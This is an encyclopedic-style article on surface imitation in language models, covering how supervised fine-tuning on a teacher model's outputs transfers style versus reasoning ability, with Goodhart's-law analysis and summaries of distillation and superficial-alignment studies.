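# Surface imitation in trained models: copying the form of reasoning, and what can be learned from another's outputs

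## What surface imitation is and why a training score can reward it

Surface imitation is copying the visible features of a behaviour, such as length, format and stock phrases, without learning the policy (the way of deciding) that produced them. The idea matters most for language models, because developers routinely train one model (the student) on text written by another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The student soon writes like the teacher, but researchers disagree about how much of the teacher's ability it also acquires, and about whether anything in principle prevents a student from learning more than the style.

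In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) compare ChatGPT's answer to a question with that of a student, an open model they had trained on ChatGPT's answers. The question is how actor-critic improves over REINFORCE. Both are algorithms for learning by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts an agent's behaviour directly from the rewards it collects, while actor-critic adds a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes the updates steadier. Both answers open with an overview, go through numbered differences and close with a paragraph beginning "Overall". ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but Gudibande and colleagues judge the student's completely inaccurate. It claims, for example, that REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action", when REINFORCE has no critic. A reader new to the subject would have had little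 basis for choosing between the two answers.

*Surface features* are the things such a reader could still check: length, layout, tone and favourite words. A scoring rubric in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which looks for signs that one model learned from another, lists many of them, from the wording of openings and closings to the choice between lists and paragraphs. *Content* is what the text asserts, here the claims about critics. *Structure* is how the steps of a piece of reasoning are connected, including which steps depend on which and where the writer tries an alternative or goes back to check. It is hard to class as either surface or content, because a writer can announce a check without doing one. A piece of reasoning is *valid* if every step obeys the rules of the procedure the writer claims to follow, whether or not the final answer is right.

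An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The policy therefore gives a probability to every token after every possible text. This definition does not separate manner from judgement, because whether to write "Overall" and whether to write that REINFORCE has a critic are both next-token choices. A surface imitator has learned the part of the policy that governs how answers look but not the part that governs which claims go into them.

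The popular name for surface imitation is "cargo cult." In *Cargo Cult Science*, a 1974 address at Caltech, Feynman described South Sea islanders who build a runway and a wooden control hut, get the form perfect, and wait for planes that never land. In *Cargo cults* (2018), Lindstrom reports that most anthropologists have dropped the phrase as misleading and even embarrassing. Lindstrom traces it to a 1945 letter in a colonial magazine and notes that the phrase lumps together very different Melanesian movements, many of them reactions to colonial rule. *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025) documents that Feynman's picture also fits few of the movements on record.

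### Training on a teacher's text

The usual way to copy a model is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which means taking an existing model and training it further to predict the tokens of chosen texts. When a teacher model wrote the texts, SFT is a form of *distillation*. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts and keeps the responses, perhaps throwing out those with wrong final answers. The student then receives a prompt and the opening tokens of the teacher's response, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The training program looks up the probability p that the student gave to the token the teacher in fact wrote, and charges a penalty of −log p. A student that was certain of the right token pays nothing. One that gave it 61% pays 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one that gave it 13.5% pays 2.0. The same thing happens at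 every position, and the loss is the average:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's t-th token, T is the number of tokens in the response, and θ is the set of the student's adjustable parameters. An optimiser shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers L, then moves to the next batch of text.

Every token has the same weight in that average. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, give the gradient of the penalty with respect to the student's raw score for each vocabulary item. If p is the probability the student computes from that score, the gradient is p − 1 for the token the teacher wrote and p for every other token. Training therefore raises the score of the teacher's token and lowers the others, and the changes are larger when the student gave the teacher's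 token a lower probability. The formula has no term for whether the token was filler or the step that decided the answer. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, apply the cargo-cult label to distilled students and claim that they receive identical updates for empty fillers and crucial logical pivots. That claim is too strong, because the size of the update depends on the probability the student gave the teacher's token.

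Distillation in its original form trains the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* how SFT can be derived from this loss. If q is the teacher's probabilities and p is the student's, the divergence is the sum of q · log(q/p) over the vocabulary. Replacing the sum with a single sample, the token that the teacher happened to write, leaves log q − log p. The log q term doesn't depend on the student, so it can be dropped, which leaves −log p, the SFT penalty. SFT on a teacher's text is therefore distillation with one sample per position. If the teacher would take one route 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a single text contains only one of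 them.

Much of the recent work concerns *reasoning traces*, or chains of thought, which are the text a model writes before answering, often thousands of tokens long. Teachers such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to write them largely through *reinforcement learning* (RL). In the form of RL most relevant to reasoning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, with no text to copy, and a program checks each final answer. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers it for those in failed ones. Hu and colleagues contrast this with SFT, arguing that the teacher writes long chains because chains like them led to correct solutions, whereas the student writes them because its examples were long. A drawback of RL is that it provides little information to learn from. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that one RL attempt yields a small, fixed amount of information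 however long it runs, while distillation yields an amount that grows with the number of tokens.

The learner's own attempts are *on-policy* data, and text from any other source, including a teacher, is *off-policy*. This distinction is independent of the one between RL and distillation. In on-policy distillation, for instance, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token by log q − log p. When a student's results improve after SFT, the text may have given it a new ability or brought out one it already had from earlier training. Bringing out an existing ability is called *elicitation*.

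### Where the improvement comes from

An invented example shows how weighting every token equally can favour style. Suppose a teacher's trace has 1,000 tokens. Style determines 980 of them, and the other 20 carry decisions: which method to try, whether a result looks wrong, and when to stop. The student's loss starts at 2.0 nats on every token, and no student can get below 0.5 nats because the teacher's own choices vary by that much.

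| Student | Loss on 980 style tokens | Loss on 20 decision tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Has learned style only | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| Has learned style and decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The full improvement is 1.50 nats per token, and style alone accounts for 1.47 of it, or 98%. The two students' training curves would look nearly the same.

The gap of 0.03 nats per token is small as an average, but it adds up to 30 nats over the whole trace. The student that learned only style therefore gives the teacher's actual trace a probability about ten trillion times smaller than the other student does. Once the loss on the style tokens reaches its floor, any further improvement has to come from the twenty decisions, so a student can still learn them under equal weighting. But the reward for doing so is small and comes late, and a developer who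 stops training when the loss curve flattens may stop too early.

Real training losses show a somewhat similar pattern. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning traces from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, and kept only traces that reached the right answer. They then trained four base models on each set of traces. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 traces and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, yet all four base models did better when trained on the gpt-oss traces. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5% over five mathematics benchmarks after training on the gpt-oss traces, compared with 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces. For the other three models, the gap was about five points.

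The two losses were measured on different texts, so the comparison does not show that the DeepSeek-R1 students copied their teacher better. The DeepSeek-R1 text may be easier to predict, as the token-by-token analysis by Li and colleagues suggests. After training on DeepSeek-R1 traces, about 75% of tokens had a loss below 0.1. The analysis also sampled words where the reasoning changes direction, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in one collection and "Thus" and "Check" in the other. The average loss on these words was 1.53 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss, which are close together and far above either overall average. DeepSeek-R1's lower overall average therefore mostly reflected its larger share of routine tokens.

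Ruan and colleagues tried to count the tokens that decide a solution's outcome. They took a model's correct solutions, swapped one token at a time for the model's next most likely alternatives, and let the model finish from there. They counted a token as critical if every swap led to a wrong final answer. Training on the critical tokens alone, under 12% of the total, beat ordinary SFT for all five models tested. The gain across eleven mathematics benchmarks was 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only half a point for Llama-3.1-8B. Since each model was trained on its own correct solutions, this is evidence about the weighting of tokens more than about copying a teacher. It does suggest that the invented 2% is on the low side, and that weighting all tokens equally makes training less effective.

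Style is not always easy for a student to learn, so high loss does not reliably identify decisions. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that students keep giving low probability to the self-talk in a teacher's trace, so these phrases take an outsized share of the updates despite carrying almost no information. The high-loss words that Li and colleagues regard as turning points include "Wait", "Actually" and "Perhaps", and may well be largely the same words. Whether "Wait" marks a decision or a verbal tic depends on what comes after it, so its loss alone cannot show which it is.

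Liu and colleagues found a stranger result in on-policy distillation. The teacher scored only one randomly chosen token in each of the student's attempts, and reasoning still improved in all nine pairings of teacher and student. Scoring only the one or two tokens on which the models' probabilities differed most, about 0.05% of the text, usually matched or beat scoring everything. With the invented numbers, a random token would be a style token 98 times in 100. Either scoring an occasional decision token is enough over thousands of attempts, or style tokens have more to do with reasoning than the example allows. Some of the best students ended up further from the teacher's distribution than they started, as measured by the divergence the method is meant to reduce. The students trained on their own text, so these experiments apply to SFT only by analogy, but they do show that a student can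 move closer to its teacher without reasoning better, and can reason better while moving further away.

### Goodhart's law, and where it stops applying

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later; *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

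*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures by mechanism. *Regressional* Goodhart arises because any imperfect measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scorers also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, someone sets the measure directly and breaks the connection that made it move with the goal. In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second agent exploits the measure for its own aims.

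The causal variant fits surface imitation best. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with answer length. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be both long and good, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, a teacher model's long reasoning traces correlate with right answers because both come from a search that was making progress. SFT can teach a student model to write long traces without teaching it to search, much as a schoolteacher who alters grades (an example from Manheim and Garrabrant) changes the record but not how much the pupils have learned.

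Li and colleagues' experiments partly support this. DeepSeek-R1's traces were longer and produced worse student models, most of which still trailed when allowed to write 96,000 tokens instead of 32,000. But length is a poor guide to a trace's quality. Removing the longest fifth of the DeepSeek-R1 traces from training lowered scores by 2.9 to 6.5 points, whereas removing the fifth with the most words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" raised them by 1.7 to 3.1 points. Presumably the longest traces come from the hardest problems, and students learn something from them for that reason.

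Regressional Goodhart also applies when someone picks a training set or a stopping point by average loss, because the average mostly measures routine text. Extremal Goodhart applies when a student is given problems that differ from its examples in kind, length or format, which researchers call *out of distribution*. Adversarial Goodhart does not apply to plain SFT, because a student that only predicts text has no aims to pursue against the measure.

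There is, however, an important respect in which SFT is not a Goodhart trap at all. Draft players on height and the best possible score belongs to a giant, who may be hopeless at basketball. The best possible SFT loss belongs to the teacher. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out the identity behind this. Averaged over what the teacher might write at a given position, the student's penalty equals

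H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where H(q), the entropy, is the teacher's own unpredictability. The student cannot change H(q), and the divergence reaches zero only when p and q are the same distribution. In the invented example H(q) is the floor of 0.50, and the student with style only sits 0.03 above it. Push this measure all the way to its limit and the result is the teacher's output distribution, decisions included.

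So the measure misleads only when a student cannot reach the optimum or has to work beyond its data. A student with fewer parameters than its teacher and a finite supply of text normally falls short of the optimum. Song and Zheng describe scaling experiments in which, for a student of fixed size and training budget, making the teacher stronger helped at first and then began to hurt. They also illustrate how this loss affects a limited student. If the teacher's distribution has two peaks and the student can represent only one, the best fit is a broad peak covering both, with much of its probability in between, where the teacher assigns little. For some tasks, there are formal arguments that a student can never reach the optimum from outputs alone.

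Even on ordinary problems, it is hard to keep a student model within its training data, because during SFT it only continues the teacher's text, while in use it continues its own. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that makes a wrong step partway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution doesn't show how to continue from that step, so a low loss on the teacher's text doesn't guarantee what the student will write next.

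## The view that imitation copies style and leaves ability unchanged

On this view, a language model gets its knowledge and skill from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. SFT on another model's answers comes later and uses far less text, so it changes how the model presents what it knows but adds little to that knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues first made this case in May 2023, when many people in the technology industry believed the opposite. Developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's conversations and claiming that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. The team behind Vicuna, for example, claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If such claims were right, anyone who could query a leading model could copy it cheaply.

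### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish *broad imitation*, which aims to reproduce the teacher model across everything users ask of it, from *targeted imitation*, which aims to reproduce it on a single task. For broad imitation they gathered existing public ChatGPT text: about 50,000 dialogues from a website where users share them, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from Discord servers. For targeted imitation they had ChatGPT write 6,000 trivia questions with short answers, modelled on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about things with Wikipedia entries. They also had it summarise 200,000 passages. They trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text.

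About 70 crowd workers compared the broad students' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good or better. The prompts left out programming because the workers could not have checked the code. The ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added more ChatGPT text. But on tests with definite right answers, covering general knowledge, trivia, programming and school mathematics, the broad students did no better than the same models before imitation, and sometimes worse. Starting from a larger base model steadily improved the scores.

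The raters had been looking at text that really did resemble ChatGPT's. Since ChatGPT writes a different answer each time, Gudibande and colleagues also measured how well a second ChatGPT answer matched the first, which gives a rough ceiling for any imitator:

| Match with a ChatGPT answer | Before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
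| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student's tone became authoritative almost at once. Most of its improvement came in the first 20 million tokens, and after 150 million it was close to the ceiling on every row.

Factual accuracy, however, fell after broad imitation. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% of Natural Questions correctly before any imitation and 15% after broad imitation. After targeted imitation it answered 27% correctly, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10% with broad data and rose to 22% with targeted data.

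Gudibande and colleagues explain this by treating fine-tuning as teaching a model to extract knowledge it already has. ChatGPT had learned far more from pretraining than LLaMA had, and they thought it unreasonable to expect a data set perhaps a thousand times smaller than LLaMA's pretraining data to make up the difference. On this account, when the teacher's answer depends on a fact the student lacks, the student cannot learn to recall that fact, so it learns to produce something that sounds like an answer. The confident nonsense about actor-critic methods seems to be an example.

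"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" lists several limitations that could change its conclusions. ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions during training, which would exaggerate its lead over the imitation models. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, though the teacher model might also have been used for some form of reinforcement learning. The data collection methods were also simple, and a determined imitator could improve on them.

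They also suspect that conversational training text clashed with the benchmarks. This matters a good deal for Natural Questions, where the prompt asks for an answer of one or two words and the scoring requires an exact match, so a student trained on conversation may lose marks for a correct but wordy answer. Some of the drop from 20% to 15% may therefore be a change in style. So may some of the rise to 27%, because the researchers seeded the 6,000 trivia questions with examples from the benchmark's own validation set and asked ChatGPT to keep the answers to a few words, which trained the targeted student to answer in the format the test requires.

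Targeted imitation closed about two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT on trivia questions. This counts against the slogan "style, not content", because a student that answers a third more questions correctly has changed in more than style. Six thousand trivia answers can include few of the answers to the test questions, so most of the extra correct answers presumably came from information LLaMA already contained, which fits the extraction account well. Broad imitation also helped with summaries. Measured by word overlap with reference summaries, which rewards style as well as content, the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 22.1 to 28.7 with broad data and only to 29.2 with targeted data. The defensible version of the 2023 finding is that SFT improves a student on the tasks its examples cover well, and that a modest collection of chats covers most tasks thinly. Gudibande and colleagues left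 open whether a far larger and more varied collection could produce a student that matches ChatGPT broadly.

### Ten worked solutions

The extraction account predicts that very few examples could be enough, provided the student already has the ability. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in mathematics in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*. Their main student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. For each benchmark, they trained it on ten worked solutions to similar problems, written by the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 64.0%, close to the 66.7% another team had reported for a much more elaborate method. Five random draws of ten examples gave nearly the same scores. Ten problems are too few to teach competition mathematics, so the student must have known most of it already.

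Yang and colleagues then damaged the ten examples in various ways to see which part of them was doing the work. The last column here is the share of the original 26-point gain that remained:

| Training examples | Average score | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 0% |
| Correct worked solutions | 64.0% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 62.6% | 94% |
| Steps in shuffled order | 52.4% | 56% |
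| Garbled text | 51.6% | 53% |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7% | 34% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% | Fell below base |

Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from learning the format and little from genuine reasoning. They give no single figure for "most", and neither does the table. The 94% comes from examples with a wrong final answer, which still contained step-by-step working to copy. Damaging the working itself removed between 44% and 66% of the gain. The conclusion also depends on what they mean by "format", which is the whole step-by-step solution procedure, including its structure as well as surface features.

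The effects varied by benchmark, which the averages don't show. Mismatched solutions more than doubled the student's score on college mathematics, from 21.6% to 45.1%, but lowered its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 54.2% to 48.4%. Shuffled steps improved the MATH500 score and left the college mathematics score unchanged. If the students had learned a single skill called format, the effects would probably have been more consistent across benchmarks.

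A more basic problem with calling the result mimicry is that the student solved 81% of the MATH500 problems after training on ten intact examples, and the scoring counted only correct final answers. A model can't reach that score just by appearing to do mathematics. A student with the same pretraining, but trained on bare answers, learned to answer without working anything out and scored 8.3%. The experiment is good evidence that SFT added no new mathematical ability, but it gives little reason to think the student has none.

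Yang and colleagues also found that adding more training data helped little. With a mixed training set, the student averaged 62.4% on four benchmarks with two examples from each source, 65.3% with ten, and 64.2% with 2,500. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that students learn format quickly and then stop improving. But the teacher averaged only 66.8% on those benchmarks, so with ten examples per source the student had less than two points left to gain from copying it better. Scores would level off like this whether the student had learned only the format or nearly everything this teacher could offer.

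The result also applies to fewer models than the paper's title suggests. Ten examples from the same teacher raised the average over six benchmarks by 23 points for both the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, but the 72-billion-parameter version gained nothing. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained 11 points at 7 billion parameters, 10 at 14 billion and 4 at 32 billion. For models above 7 billion parameters, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited the gains. Outside the Qwen family, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.6% to 11.2%, while DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-7B barely changed.

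So what a model learned in pretraining matters more than its size. The instruction-tuned version of DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 37.8%, while the base model with ten examples scored 10.2%. Either the developers' longer training taught the model some mathematics, or ten examples were too few to bring out what the base model already knew. Neither possibility supports a general claim that post-training improves mathematics scores mostly by teaching format.

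### Broad imitation with newer models

The finding about broad imitation has held up well. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to repeating the original test. The researchers trained various students on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday chat requests, and tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores for following instructions and for general knowledge mostly did not change, but some students became much worse at mathematics. Qwen models got worse even when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both far stronger than the student. Removing the few mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference.

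The researchers tentatively conclude that the student had learned a way of reasoning that it was bad at using. Their best evidence comes from students trained on the outputs of a small Llama model. Briefly training such a student on unrelated chat answers it had written before the imitation usually restored its performance in mathematics. That little chat data could not have retaught competition mathematics, so the ability must have survived. In another experiment, the researchers labelled the training data with one of two modes, and the student became worse in one mode but solved problems as well as before in the other. In these cases the student kept its ability, but the new style interfered with using it. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama student did not fully recover when the researchers had updated all its weights, and allowing a Qwen student up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed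 its loss without removing it.

Other work also finds that how close the text is to the student's own matters more than how good the teacher is. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares the same training responses rewritten by different models. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 lowered the student's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved the score about as well as the student's own rewrites did. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that a stronger model's polished solutions can leave small models worse at mathematics than solutions they wrote themselves. Yang and colleagues had seen an extreme case, in which training on ten solutions by DeepSeek-R1 lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 34.5% to 31.2%, whereas training on ten by its instruction-tuned sibling raised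 it to 57.3%.

None of these experiments tests imitation on a vastly larger scale, which Gudibande and colleagues left open as a possibility. Some companies may have tried it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese laboratories collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figure doesn't measure how much ability the laboratories gained, and published accounts disagree about how much distillation transfers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 states that models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks, which is close to the 2023 finding. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes the memorandum and replies that this was true until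 recently but no longer consistently holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published two months before the memorandum, describes distillation as an efficient transfer of knowledge and capability with minimal loss. The Forum is an industry body for the leading laboratories, which have an interest in treating copying as a serious threat.

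### Targeted imitation with stronger students

The evidence for this view is weaker where the training examples match the test, although one recent result supports it. Kim (2026), in *Compete then Collaborate*, trained coding models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on Python solutions by Claude, Codex and Grok, keeping only solutions that passed hidden tests. Every model scored lower after training. The smaller model fell from 76.7% to between 69.3% and 74.0%, depending on the teacher, and the larger one from 82.0% to between 77.3% and 80.0%. Kim concludes that imitation transfers style, which a competent coder already has. But the test had 150 problems, so the drops amount to three to eleven problems each, and the training problems were simple ones of a kind that both models could mostly solve already.

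Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to separate style from skill by changing the teacher. They studied DeepSeek-R1's traces and wrote a template of its habits, such as stopping to say "Wait" or "Let me double-check". They then had GPT-4o, which has no special training in long reasoning, solve problems in that manner. Each teacher supplied about 18,000 traces with correct answers. The students' scores on MATH500 were:

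| Student | Before training | Questions and answers only | GPT-4o traces in R1's style | R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 36.4% | 40.6% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Ministral, 8B | 52.8% | 56.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 76.8% | 78.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |

The imitation traces gave the two smaller students 87% and 95% of the gain from real ones, but gave the 32-billion-parameter student only 54%. The largest student's share was 56% on GPQA and 82% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, though the AIME figure is unreliable because it is based on just 30 problems. This is weak evidence, from one model, that stronger students learn more from a better reasoner's traces than its mannerisms. Lippmann and Yang deny that style alone improves reasoning, since GPT-4o's traces also contained correct mathematics. When they altered those traces to end in wrong answers, the students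 kept only 41% to 52% of the gain on MATH500. Wrong answers had done almost no harm in the ten-example experiment. The results probably differ because a student trained on thousands of wrong answers learns something from them.

Even a large gain from training on a teacher's text can come mostly from drawing out ability the model already had. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B went from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Training on questions and answers alone raised its score only to 3.4%. A starting score below 1% on school arithmetic suggests that the model wasn't answering in a usable form. On the harder MATH benchmark, training on the traces raised its score to between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers alone.

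Results from chemistry challenge the view more seriously. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained two Qwen models to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The teacher, Kimi K3, wrote explanations of 40,000 reactions, and the students learned to write the explanation followed by the product. Accuracy on new reactions rose from 1.2% to 31.0% for the 8-billion-parameter student and from 26.3% to 79.0% for the 27-billion-parameter student. Kimi K3 itself scored 57.4%. The researchers also checked whether the smaller model had failed before training only because it answered in the wrong form. When they put eight worked examples in its prompt, 89% of its completed answers had the right form, but its accuracy was only 2%, and more than half of its valid answers repeated the starting material. Its improvement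 after training therefore required learning something about reactions.

However, it also learned from a source other than the teacher. The products in the training data came from patent records, and Kimi K3 had access to them while writing its explanations. The students therefore had 40,000 correct answers to learn from as well as the teacher's text, so a student that beats its teacher here has done more than imitate it. The students also learned the conventions of the data set, which often leaves out the chemical that drives a reaction, while Kimi K3 took the test without that training. Part of the larger student's gain came from writing shorter responses. Before training, fewer than half of its attempts reached an answer within the length limit.

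The smaller student, Qwen3-8B, learned its teacher's style as well as the chemistry. Before training, all of its traces contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". After training, 13% did, close to the 11% of explanations from its teacher, Kimi K3. When Aneesh and colleagues then asked the student to consider alternatives before answering, it used such phrases more than twice as often but was no more accurate. Hu and colleagues describe a comparable gap in effort, in which the length of a distilled student's reasoning tracks the difficulty of the problem less closely than its teacher's does. When Aneesh and colleagues told the chemistry student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its incorrect ones.

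## The view that copied form unlocks ability the student already has

Some researchers accept that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability but still expect imitation to help a great deal. A student may know enough mathematics to solve a hard problem yet rarely approach it in a way that leads to a solution. Text that shows how good reasoning proceeds could then raise its scores sharply without teaching it any new mathematics, because the student copies the form and supplies the content from its own knowledge. The ten-example experiment of Yang and colleagues is at least as consistent with this interpretation as with their more pessimistic one.

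### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In May 2023, the same month as Gudibande and colleagues' critique of imitation, Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

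"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the researchers wrote another 200 in a uniform, helpful tone. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the resulting model's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and DaVinci003's 65% of the time. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The workers also tended to prefer the fine-tuned model's responses to those of a LLaMA of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

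These ratings are the same kind that had made ChatGPT's imitators look nearly as good as ChatGPT. They show that 1,000 examples can teach a strong model to answer like an assistant, but they don't show how capable the model is. Zhou and colleagues also found that perplexity, which is computed from the same loss that SFT minimises, did not track the quality of the responses, so they chose the stopping point by hand.

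*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* took the hypothesis further and reported strong results from putting examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Results in mathematics have been less consistent. When Yang and colleagues put two worked solutions into the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, rose from 16.6% to 29.8%, but its score on GSM8K fell from 57.7% to 28.1%. Fine-tuning on ten solutions had raised both scores.

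The hypothesis soon met objections. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what changes after pretraining is limited to a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning is less superficial. Other critics pointed out that scores keep rising as developers add more post-training data, which they considered incompatible with the model already having the ability.

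Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

T is a task, δ is a target score, θ is the pretrained model's weights, and P is any program that may use those weights. C is the length in bits of the shortest program that gets the model to the target score. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one if the program can call the model.

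Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built several kinds of programs and measured their lengths, which gives an upper bound. One kind contains training examples, compressed using the model itself, and fine-tunes the model on them. This compression takes about −log₂ p bits per token, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. The program's length is therefore roughly the total SFT penalty on its examples, in bits, and text to which the model already assigns high probability adds little to it.

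A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph of uncompressed text, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Some of the improvement presumably came from getting the model to answer in a form the scorer accepts, but a program that short could not contain school arithmetic. The programs also did little for a model without pretraining. The best score from a randomly initialised 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained one.

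The same measurements partly support the critics. A program of 151 kilobytes took the larger Olmo3 to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the score did not level off until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. A little information produces most of the improvement, but the last few points may need far more. On this account, evidence that more data keeps helping does not refute the hypothesis, because the amount of information needed depends on the target score.

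### Long reasoning from 17,000 traces

School arithmetic is an easy case. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tried competition problems and programming. (They are a different team from Li, Xi and colleagues, who compared traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss.) Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that already answered step by step but almost never stopped to reconsider. They fine-tuned it on 17,000 reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and compared it with o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model:

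| Benchmark | Before training | After 17,000 traces | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8% | 90.8% | 85.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6% | 60.3% | 59.2% |
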